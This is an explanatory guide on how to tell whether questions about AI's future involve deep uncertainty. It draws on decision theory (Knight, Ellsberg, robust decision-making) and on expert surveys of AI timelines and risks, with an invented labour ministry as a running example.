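# How to Tell Whether a Question About AI Lies in Deep Uncertainty

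## What deep uncertainty is and why the classification matters

Deep uncertainty is a term from policy analysis for decisions in which the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, how the situation works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how much each outcome is worth. Analysts apply it to climate policy, defence, infrastructure and the regulation of new technologies. Some questions about artificial intelligence are deeply uncertain and others are not. Schedules and past cases can help estimate whether a half-built data centre will open by next spring, but there may be no shared model or probability for whether AI systems will do most office work without supervision by 2035. People planning around such questions need to know which kind they face, because the sensible way to make a decision is different for each.

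### The definition

The usual definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that relates the main driving forces to one another, the probability distributions for the model's key variables and parameters (how likely each possible value is), and how to value the possible outcomes.

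The example throughout is an invented labour ministry that wants to know whether AI systems will do most office work by 2035. One adviser thinks that AI speeds up AI research, so each advance makes the next one come faster, while another thinks that firms reorganise slowly whatever the software can do. They disagree about the model. Two advisers who share a model may still disagree about probabilities, such as how likely the cost of running the systems is to fall quickly. And people in the ministry who agree on the model and the probabilities may still disagree about value, such as whether cheaper services make up for lost wages.

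The wording has changed little since 2003. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* refers to "experts or stakeholders" instead of the 2003 text's analysts and parties to a decision, but keeps the three parts. Restatements from 2019 onward divide the list slightly differently, starting with the outside conditions that affect a system, then how the system works and where its boundaries lie, then the outcomes and their relative importance. The two lists are nearly equivalent for classifying a question.

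### Deep is different from wide

Whether uncertainty is deep does not depend on how wide the range of possibilities is. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, nobody can say which ticket will win, but everyone agrees that each has one chance in a million and can calculate from that number. This is well-characterised uncertainty, because one agreed distribution describes it adequately. Now suppose that two engineers put the chance of a serious failure at 1% and at 3%, using models that share no assumptions, and neither can persuade the other. This uncertainty is deep even though the range is narrow, and the disagreement matters if the decision would change at 2%.

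A single problem may include some questions that lie in deep uncertainty and others that don't. Lempert and colleagues think scientists might agree on a probability distribution for a physical parameter, such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, that would convince any reasonable party. They see no prospect of similar agreement on how likely new technology is to make emission cuts much cheaper. So we should classify individual questions rather than a topic as broad as "the future of AI".

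Whether uncertainty is deep also depends on who has to decide and by when. *Deep Uncertainty*, an undated note listing the decision analyst Simon French as its contact, describes cases in which experts assign probabilities across the entire range from 0 to 1, or do not even agree on which events to consider. The note treats the obstacle as practical, because no study could bring the experts to agreement before somebody has to act. It does not claim that a probability is inconceivable in such cases. On that reading, a question can be deeply uncertain for a ministry that must decide in March but well characterised for its successor ten years later.

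### What a missing probability does to choice

The distinction is a century old. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why some businesses make a profit under competition. He argued that ignorance of individual results is harmless as long as the businessman knows every possible outcome and its probability. Say a firm runs a thousand ventures, each with a 2% chance of losing $50,000. It cannot tell which ventures will fail, but it can add $1,000 to the cost of each, since over many ventures the losses become a fixed cost. Every competitor can make the same calculation, so nobody earns a profit from it. When nobody knows the probability of a loss, this calculation is impossible and people act on opinion. Knight called the measurable kind "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty", and many economists still use the words that way.

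Knight's argument was about markets. Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, showed how lacking a probability affects an individual's choices. Ellsberg was challenging the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage had proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms acts as if they assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities.

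Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before someone draws one ball, a player makes two choices. The first is between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. The second is between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

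| Bet | Chance of winning, across every urn that fits the description |
|---|---|
| Red | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. Both choices look sensible, but no single probability of black, *b*, is consistent with both. Preferring red, which has a known 1/3 chance, to black implies that *b* is below 1/3. Red-or-yellow wins unless the ball is black, so its chance is 1 − *b*. Preferring black-or-yellow, which has a known 2/3 chance, implies that 1 − *b* is below 2/3, so *b* is above 1/3.

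Ellsberg concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities, even roughly, from choices like these. He also insisted that the choices are deliberate and orderly and that a simple rule can describe them. One possible rule, illustrated in the table, is to judge each bet by its worst possible urn, which leads a player to pick red (1/3 against 0) and then black-or-yellow (2/3 against 1/3). How common the pattern is remains open to argument. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, ran an experiment on a smaller urn, with ten red balls and twenty black or white, and reported aversion to the unknown mixture only as a secondary phenomenon. That counts against treating the pattern as a law of human behaviour, but Ellsberg's claim that a reasonable person may choose this way can be true without such a law.

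### What the classification changes

With agreed probabilities, the usual method is to predict and then act. The analyst lists the options, works out what each would bring in each possible future, weights the results by the probabilities and takes the option with the best average. Without agreed probabilities there is no agreed average. Lempert and colleagues propose looking instead for a robust option, one that does tolerably well against the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures and by the lights of people with different values. Their measure is regret:

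Regret of option *j* in future *f* = (result of the best available option in *f*) − (result of *j* in *f*)

A robust option has small regret in many futures, even if it is the best one in none of them.

Suppose the labour ministry has three options for retraining office workers: wait, build a full national service now, or start a pilot that it can expand later. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Score if AI does not do most office work by 2035 | Score if it does | Largest regret |
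|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Full service now | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Pilot that can grow | 80 | 70 | 20 |

If everyone agrees that the machines have a 10% chance of succeeding, waiting is best: it scores 90 on average, against 79 for the pilot and 45 for the full service. If everyone agrees on 80%, the full service is best with 80, against 72 for the pilot and 20 for waiting. The pilot is best for any probability between about 22% and 67%. But if half the advisers say 10%, half say 80%, and neither half will change its estimate, the pilot is attractive because it can never score more than 20 points below the best choice.

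The pilot's other merit is that the ministry can revise it. Robust plans are often adaptive in this way. They specify what to do now, which signals to watch for, and how to change course when those signals appear. A firm takes this approach when it tries a product in one city before selling it everywhere.

This kind of analysis can also start with the option instead of the forecast. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a stylised study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts first asked which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the existing system below 95% reliability. This split all future climates into two groups, too dry and wet enough, and the analysts then needed a probability only for that division. Similarly, the ministry's advisers don't need to agree on an exact figure, only on where the probability lies relative to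 the thresholds of 22% and 67%. If every serious estimate were below 20%, the ministry should wait, even if the advisers still disagreed.

Robustness has its own faults. The best-known version of the rule, which picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, can be far too sensitive to one unlikely and terrible future. It also gives a view held by one person the same weight as a view held by a thousand, and it gives participants an incentive to lie about what they expect. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge these defects and use regret to search for the futures in which a plan fails. People then debate those futures and use their judgement to make the final choice. The researchers also accept that robustness does not suit everyone. An entrepreneur who wants a small chance of great wealth has little use for an option that is never far from the best.

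### The cost of getting it wrong

The ministry can lose points by misclassifying the question in either direction. Suppose the evidence supports 10% and all the advisers would have accepted that figure. If the ministry classifies the question as deeply uncertain and runs the pilot, it averages 79 points instead of 90. Suppose instead that the ministry treats one adviser's 10% as settled when a fuller look at the evidence would have supported 80%. It then waits, and averages 20 points when it could have had 80.

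In this example, false confidence loses more points than the needless hedge, but this won't always be so. If the pilot scored 60 instead of 80 in the future without automation, the needless hedge would lose 29 points. Where hedging gives up a lot and mistakes are easy to undo, calling a question deeply uncertain too readily is worse than being falsely confident.

RAND warns that decision-makers who wrongly assume they know what the future holds risk overconfidence, missed opportunities and policies that fail at the first surprise. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice built on predictions can undermine trust under deep uncertainty. One way this could happen, the 2003 study suggests, is that the parties to a dispute, knowing which probabilities favour which policies, each pick the ones that support their own side. Their disagreement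 about policy then continues as an argument about forecasts.

The opposite mistake is to call a question deeply uncertain when it isn't. An analyst who does this may throw away a good record of past cases, and the label gives an official who wants to delay a respectable reason to do so. When an expert declines to give a number, other people will supply their own, usually on less evidence.

### The Bayesian objection

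Many decision theorists think the classification rests on a mistake. For a Bayesian, a probability is a person's degree of belief and doesn't require a long record of frequencies, so anyone with an opinion about an event can state a probability for it. People who refuse to state one still reveal something about their belief when they choose. If the ministry picks the pilot, it has acted as though the chance of automation lay between 22% and 67%. On this view, it would be more honest to state that range and let others check it.

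On this view, probabilities can be assigned even under complete ignorance. With *n* possible outcomes and no reason to favour any of them, each gets a probability of 1/*n*. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow therefore get 1/3 each, and a player should be indifferent within both pairs of bets. When experts disagree, their estimates can be averaged. Advisers' estimates of 10% and 80% average to 45%, and at 45% the pilot has the highest expected value, so there is no need to appeal to robustness. What people call deep uncertainty is then just a rather flat distribution. *Deep Uncertainty* reports that many analysts believe subjective probability is all anyone needs, if combined with careful checks of how far the answer depends on the inputs. Lempert and colleagues concede that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold.

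It is a strong objection, and its weakest part is the 1/*n*. Equal weights depend on how one divides up the outcomes, and ignorance does not come with a division. The ministry could divide its question in any of these ways:

| Division of the outcomes | Chance of automation by 2035 under equal weights | Best option on average |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035; not by 2035 | 1/2 | Pilot |
| By 2035; 2036–2045; 2046–2055; 2056–2065; later or never | 1/5 | Wait |
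| By 2035, with an American developer first; by 2035, with a Chinese developer first; by 2035, with another developer first; not by 2035 | 3/4 | Full service |

The recommendation changes from row to row even though the information stays the same. The mathematics cannot determine which row to use. As Helgeson points out, formal decision theory starts from a finished table of options, states and consequences, so someone must divide up the possibilities before anyone can assign probabilities.

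A careful Bayesian will answer that nobody should apply 1/*n* blindly. People should use everything they know to assign probabilities to the finest available division of the possibilities, then add them up. The total will then not depend on the labels. This is correct, and it keeps a single person's beliefs coherent, but it makes the distribution a personal judgement again, which another well-informed person may reject.

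The more serious reply is that several distributions may be reasonable and may lead to different decisions. Averaging the advisers' estimates to 45% assumes that both advisers deserve equal weight. If the cautious adviser gets nine times the weight of the other, the average is 17%, and the ministry should wait. The parties then disagree about the weights, and it isn't always possible to tell beforehand who deserves more. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 noted commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One predicted that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another that three hours would be a long day's work. As Lempert and colleagues remark, nobody at the time could have known which contributors to believe.

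Some theorists have therefore stopped requiring a single distribution. In the models that Helgeson surveys, a set of probability functions represents what a person believes, sometimes with weights that mark some functions as more credible. Suppose the ministry's set runs from 10% to 80%, and it judges each option by the least favourable probability in the set, as in the worst-urn rule from Ellsberg's example. Waiting then scores 20, the full service 45 and the pilot 72. If new evidence shrinks the set to between 10% and 20%, waiting beats the pilot at every point in it, and the difficulty disappears. Somebody still has to judge how wide the set should be, and if it runs from 0 to 1, the ministry would be judging each option purely by its worst case.

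The objection shows that an official who decides alone can always write down a number and act on it, but it gives a second official no reason to accept that number. The classification requires only the weaker claim that, for some questions, the people who must act together in the time they have do not agree on any one distribution. The note *Deep Uncertainty* seems right to claim practical rather than conceptual impossibility.

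### The five signs

Nobody can directly observe how deep the uncertainty about a question is, so anyone classifying the question has to look for five signs that tend to accompany deep uncertainty. Experts disagree widely and persistently. Formal models of the same question give conflicting answers. People's answers change when the wording does. There is no agreed reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough for their frequencies to apply. There is also no near-term proxy, meaning an event that will be settled soon and whose result should change opinion on the main question.

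Expert disagreement and conflicting models follow almost directly from the definition, which covers parties who cannot agree on probabilities or on a model. The other three are indirect evidence. If rewording a question changes people's answers a lot, they probably had no settled probability to report, which is relevant to the "do not know" half of the definition. The lack of a reference class removes the most common way to agree on a probability, though people sometimes agree without one. The lack of a near-term proxy suggests that any disagreement will outlast the decision, but it is not evidence that a disagreement exists. None of the five tests whether people agree on the value of outcomes. A ministry whose advisers agree on every forecast may still face deep uncertainty because they cannot agree on what counts as a good result, so it has to check for that separately.

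Nobody appears to have validated this kind of checklist. To do so, a researcher would have to apply the signs to many questions, record the verdicts, and check years later whether single forecasts had served decision-makers worse on the questions marked deep. The results would still be hard to interpret, because one surprising outcome doesn't show that a probability distribution was bad. So there is no score above which a question counts as deep, and weighing the signs takes judgement. Other people can check that judgement only if whoever makes it writes down the evidence for each sign.

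## Stating the question so that it can be tested

The labour ministry's question, whether AI systems will do most office work by 2035, is still too vague to test. If one adviser answers 10% and another 80%, they may expect different futures, or they may be answering different questions. The first may mean work that firms will have handed over to machines, and the second work that machines could do if firms let them. The two could agree about everything that will happen, and their answers would still look like a sign of deep uncertainty. The first step is therefore to specify the outcome, the date, the conditions assumed, the decision the answer will inform, and the people whose agreement matters.

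### What to fix

People on opposite sides of the question must be able to check the outcome afterwards and get the same result. "Most office work" could mean most hours, most tasks or most jobs, and each could give a different answer. The date also has to be exact, because "by 2035" could mean by the start of that year or by the end, a difference of twelve months.

People often leave a question's conditions unstated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm within five years, first if governments and firms carried on as they were and then if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For the risk labelled "dangerous capabilities", the average estimate fell from about 22% to 12%. Two experts with the same beliefs could differ by that much if they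 assumed different policies without saying so. The second condition was still vague, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different measures.

The decision determines how precise the answer has to be. With the ministry's thresholds of 22% and 67%, a dispute over whether the figure is 30% or 50% would not matter, because both fall between the thresholds. If no possible answer would change what anyone does, there is little point in classifying the question.

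Finally, somebody has to name the people whose agreement matters, preferably before anyone gives an estimate. Otherwise, a ministry can produce agreement by consulting only its own economists and leaving out everyone likely to object, or an opponent of its policy can prevent agreement by inviting a contrarian.

### Splitting a compound question

"Will AI be a catastrophe?" mixes three kinds of question, although it looks like a single factual one and people do answer it with a single percentage. Factual questions are about what is or will be true and what causes what. Definitional questions are about what a word covers. Value questions are about how good or bad something is, or who ought to do what.

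| Part of the question | Kind | Is it deep? |
|---|---|---|
| How many deaths, or how much lost money, make a catastrophe? | Definitional | No, once the parties pick a threshold for the purpose at hand |
| Will criminals using AI cause more than $100 billion of losses in a single year before 2031? | Factual | Perhaps not, since records of past cybercrime give a starting point |
| Will an AI system that nobody can control kill more than a million people before 2031? | Factual | Quite possibly, since there are no past cases and experts dispute the mechanism |
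| Is the lasting loss of democratic government as bad as a million deaths? | Value | Yes, if the parties have to rank the two and cannot agree |

How catastrophe is defined can change the estimates a great deal. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year. Under the final definition, their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. Comparing these figures as if "catastrophe" meant the same thing in each would make the experts seem dozens or hundreds of times apart.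 The tournaments also had different participants, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but we can't tell how much it explains until both groups answer the same question.

A scale can also contain a value judgement. The top level of this one put a million deaths alongside irreversible authoritarian rule, though the researchers concede that such rule might be closer to 100 million deaths. An expert who rejects the equivalence may give a different probability even while expecting the same events.

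When a question is split, the answers to its parts are not enough to answer the whole question. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85% when the risks are independent and 10% when the catastrophes always occur together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, so an analyst whose decision depends on it has to ask for it separately.

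### Sorting real disagreements by kind

Saeri and colleagues also roughly sort what experts disagree about. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were, from AI developers to the general public, and how responsible each actor was for dealing with it. The researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

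Agreement was greatest at the extremes. Where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the consensus rule, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues regard the remaining disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, because better evidence about who is exposed could in principle resolve it. They regard disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that it is about values. More data will not settle whether a cloud provider should answer for harm done by many interacting AI systems, because that depends on how much blame one attaches to distant causes.

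This reading is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it, and their questionnaire could not have confirmed it. They defined responsibility as a combination of whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and how much it contributes to the harm. Only the first is plainly a value question. If one expert rates a cloud provider 2 and another rates it 4, they may agree about its duties and disagree about what it can do, but there is no way to tell because each gave a single number. The sample is also limited, because 79% of participants came from Europe or North America and some nominated themselves through a public form, which may have attracted people more worried than their colleagues.

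In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to measure the kinds of disagreement directly, using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has hosted many prominent AI researchers and executives. Language models summarised each guest's views and broke every argument into premises of five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root if it did not depend on any other. In 7,477 pairs of arguments about extinction risk, causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots and forecasts 25.7%.

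One pair was the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible. The models identified seven disagreements, none of them about whether extinction would be bad, and traced them to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved systems could stop a rogue one, and whether the history of successful countermeasures is any guide to an accident that allows no second chance.

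Truong and colleagues describe these three questions as specific and researchable. That is an improvement on arguing about "doom", but a researchable question may still have no answer when somebody needs one. For example, watching AI improve may be the only way to learn whether it improves gradually. A purely factual dispute can therefore be just as deep as a dispute about values. Knowing whether a dispute is about facts or values helps an analyst choose between collecting evidence and starting a negotiation, but it doesn't show whether the evidence will arrive in time.

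The percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. They come from one programme with one host, whose guests are public figures speaking to an audience. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from summaries written by language models. Nobody did a comparable check of the later stages, which produced the percentages. On extinction risk, the two models that did the initial work both found the recorded clash in 74% of cases, and placed it on exactly the same premises in 60%. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found that language models tend to attribute too many conflicts to causal beliefs, which could have inflated the largest category here.

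The two largest categories are also hard to tell apart. A speaker can turn a forecast, such as "AI will escape our control," into a causal claim by adding a reason, as in "AI that rewrites its own code will escape our control." It is safer to combine them and say that about two-thirds of the roots concerned how AI will develop and why.

### When a survey question measures the wrong thing

Even careful researchers can ask one question and report the answer to another. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and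 the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%, and it is certainly not 55%. The arithmetic for the panel follows an argument by the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Leaving out the moderate scenario for simplicity:

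Expected share choosing "rapid" = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the probability that progress is rapid, *a* is the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* is the share who will choose it if it isn't. An expert who believes that *p* is 23%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 20% should expect a share of 36%. Working backwards, an answer of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about AI:

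| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid (*b*) | Probability of rapid progress (*p*) behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Three experts with these beliefs would give the same answer, so an analyst looking for disagreement would find none. Experts who agree about AI can also give different answers because they have different opinions of their fellow panelists.

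The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores answers by squared error, so experts should give the expected share. Under absolute error, the expert who expects 36% should have answered 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people will work this out during a survey, especially when the question is three and a half pages long. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said that he had misread it. The 23% is probably an average of answers to more than one question, and no later analysis can separate them.

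The institute asked about the panel's votes because anyone will be able to count them in 2030, when people may still be arguing about which scenario came true. It can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that an expert's prediction of what the panel will say can be useful even when the expert's own opinion won't change. He added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that one bad question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and then adding questions about how the panel would vote, which would reveal *p* and still give the institute something to score.

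Bouchard's other complaint was that the slowest scenario already assumed fast progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the report, replied that "best matching" covered anything slower, that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, and that other questions allowed for very little progress. Bouchard answered that the lack of a slower option might still raise people's estimates, which nobody can check without trying a second version of the question.

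Murphy also mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard considered the same scenario close to human-level general AI. People who read one description so differently disagree about what AI can do now or about what the words mean, so a spread in their answers is weak evidence of how uncertain the outcome in 2030 is.

### Points to settle before any test

The ministry could write down the following before it looks for any of the five signs.

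1. The outcome and its measure: AI systems do more than half of the office work in the country, counted in the hours it would have taken staff in 2025, without a person checking each result. A yearly survey of employers supplies the figure.
2. The date: 31 December 2035.
3. The conditions: no new law restricts automation, and the ministry's own retraining programme does not count as a change of conditions.
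4. The decision: wait, run a pilot or build the full service, with thresholds at 22% and 67%.
5. The people: the ministry, the treasury, and the unions and employers who would share the cost.
6. The parts: the parties choose the definitions, test the factual parts for the five signs, and negotiate over values such as how to weigh lost wages against cheaper services.
7. The form of the answer: each adviser gives a probability that the outcome will happen, and every later report uses the same wording.
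8. A trial: a few people answer the question while thinking aloud. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts and adjusted their severity scale as a result.

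## Measuring how far experts disagree

Once the ministry has settled the wording of its question, it can ask several people for a probability and see how far apart their answers are. News reports on expert opinion usually lead with an average, which doesn't show this spread. The mean of ten advisers' answers is 10% if they all answer 10%, but also if nine answer 1% and the tenth answers 91%.

### Points and odds

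The simplest measure of spread is the interquartile range, which is the difference between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list. One person who answers 100% as a protest barely changes it.

Experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, disagree widely on some questions. In 2025 they estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous unsolved problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an upper quartile of 81% and a lower quartile of 30%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the same figures but describes the event as AI solving such a problem or substantially helping to solve it, which is much easier. He also reports that the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040,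 while the bottom quarter expected 10%.

Percentage points work badly for small probabilities. An estimate of 3% is ten times an estimate of 0.3%, yet the two are less than three points apart. Comparing odds avoids this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

Ratio of odds = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Here *p* is the higher answer and *q* the lower.

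| Lower answer | Higher answer | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 81% | 51 | 10 |
| 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 | 10 |

Which measure to use depends on the decision. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 0.3% chance of it means an expected loss of $3 billion, and a 3% chance means $30 billion. A $10 billion programme that removed the danger would be worth buying only on the second estimate. The same disagreement would not change the labour ministry's decision, because its lowest threshold is 22%.

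In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, specialists gave higher estimates of the risk from AI than superforecasters did. Kauk (2026) describes the difference as roughly tenfold in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. On a chart with an axis from 0 to 100%, the two groups could appear to agree.

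Some people answer exactly 0%, which makes any ratio of odds infinite. It is therefore best to count the zeros separately and calculate the ratio from the quartiles if neither is zero.

### A precise average is not agreement

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing answers from people it had invited by mistake.

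One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The 2023 round shows how such a spread can disappear behind a precise average. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Kauk went back to the individual answers and found that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 23 points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval around a mean then gives:

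Margin = 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of answers) = 1.96 × 23 ÷ √1,321 ≈ 1.2 points

If a newspaper accurately reported a survey result as "16%, give or take one point", the margin would describe only how precisely the survey had estimated the average, but many readers would think that the researchers agreed. Quadrupling the number of respondents would halve the margin even if nobody changed their mind. Grace and colleagues warn readers about this in their forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task. The confidence band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was almost four times as large, not because the predictions had converged.

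The median can mislead too. It doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two points. People like round numbers, so a modest shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the pooled 2024 answers, the share was 51%, at the top of that range.

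Publishing the distribution of responses shows how far experts disagree, but even people who know this don't always do it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of its survey data, calls showing the range of responses one of the most important improvements, but leaves the range out of the summary chart to keep it legible.

### One cluster or two

Two sets of answers can have the same interquartile range but very different distributions. A single broad cluster suggests that experts weigh much the same considerations differently. Two clusters with a gap between them suggest that experts have different models of how the situation works, which is closer to the definition of deep uncertainty. A histogram shows this difference more clearly than any single number.

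The extinction answers look more like one lopsided cluster than the two opposing camps people often picture. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave high figures. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely good. AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. The cluster is still very wide, with answers running from 0% to 70%.

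Splitting the answers by group also helps. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that improve AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies. The interviews show where to look for a divide, but there are too few of them to show how large it is.

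In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively. The institute also asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, and the medians were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. The groups almost agreed about the next eight months even though their medians for the eight-hour tasks were up to nine years apart, so agreement about the near future is poor evidence of agreement about later years.

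Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, although in the 2022 tournament they had been much less worried. The questions were different, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. Still, an analyst can't assume that a gap measured on one question about AI applies to another.

### From raw answers to a verdict

Suppose the ministry puts its question to eight economists and four software engineers, who answer privately. One engineer writes "0.8" on a form that asks for a percentage but adds a note that the chance is four in five, so the ministry corrects the answer to 80%. It then asks everyone what they took the question to mean. Two of the engineers, who had answered 75% and 80%, had been thinking of work that machines could do, whether or not employers allowed it. They reread the definition and change their answers to 30% and 35%.

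| | Answers in order (%) | Median | Quartiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After correcting the slip | 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 60, 70, 75, 80 | 13.5% | 6.5% and 65% | 30.3% |
| After two advisers reread the question | 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 35, 60, 70 | 13.5% | 6.5% and 32.5% | 22.8% |

The estimates in the first row form two clusters, with none between 20% and 60%. The pilot is the best option at the mean estimate of 30.3%, but it is the best option on only one adviser's own estimate. Eight advisers would wait and three would build the full service.

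Rereading the question cuts the interquartile range from 58.5 points to 26, and the ratio of odds between the quartiles from about 27 to about 7. Eight advisers would still wait, three would now run the pilot and one would build the full service. The mean is barely above the 22% threshold. If the engineer who answered 70% had said 60%, the mean would have been 21.9%, which favours waiting. The mean also depends on who was asked, because all the economists answered 20% or below and all the engineers 30% or above. With eight engineers and four economists holding the same views, it would be about 36%.

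The advisers disagree widely enough to matter, mainly about whether to wait or run the pilot. There is no standard cutoff for wide disagreement, so the ministry uses the thresholds at which its own decision would change.

### False alarms

The two engineers' misreading was easy to find, but sometimes people across a whole field use a word differently. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defining it as a system that matches a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The French magazine Alliancy, in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, took the 22.3% figure as a sign that researchers still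 disagree about the definition. That seems right, because the researchers have access to much the same systems. Much of the spread would probably have disappeared if the poll had named particular tasks.

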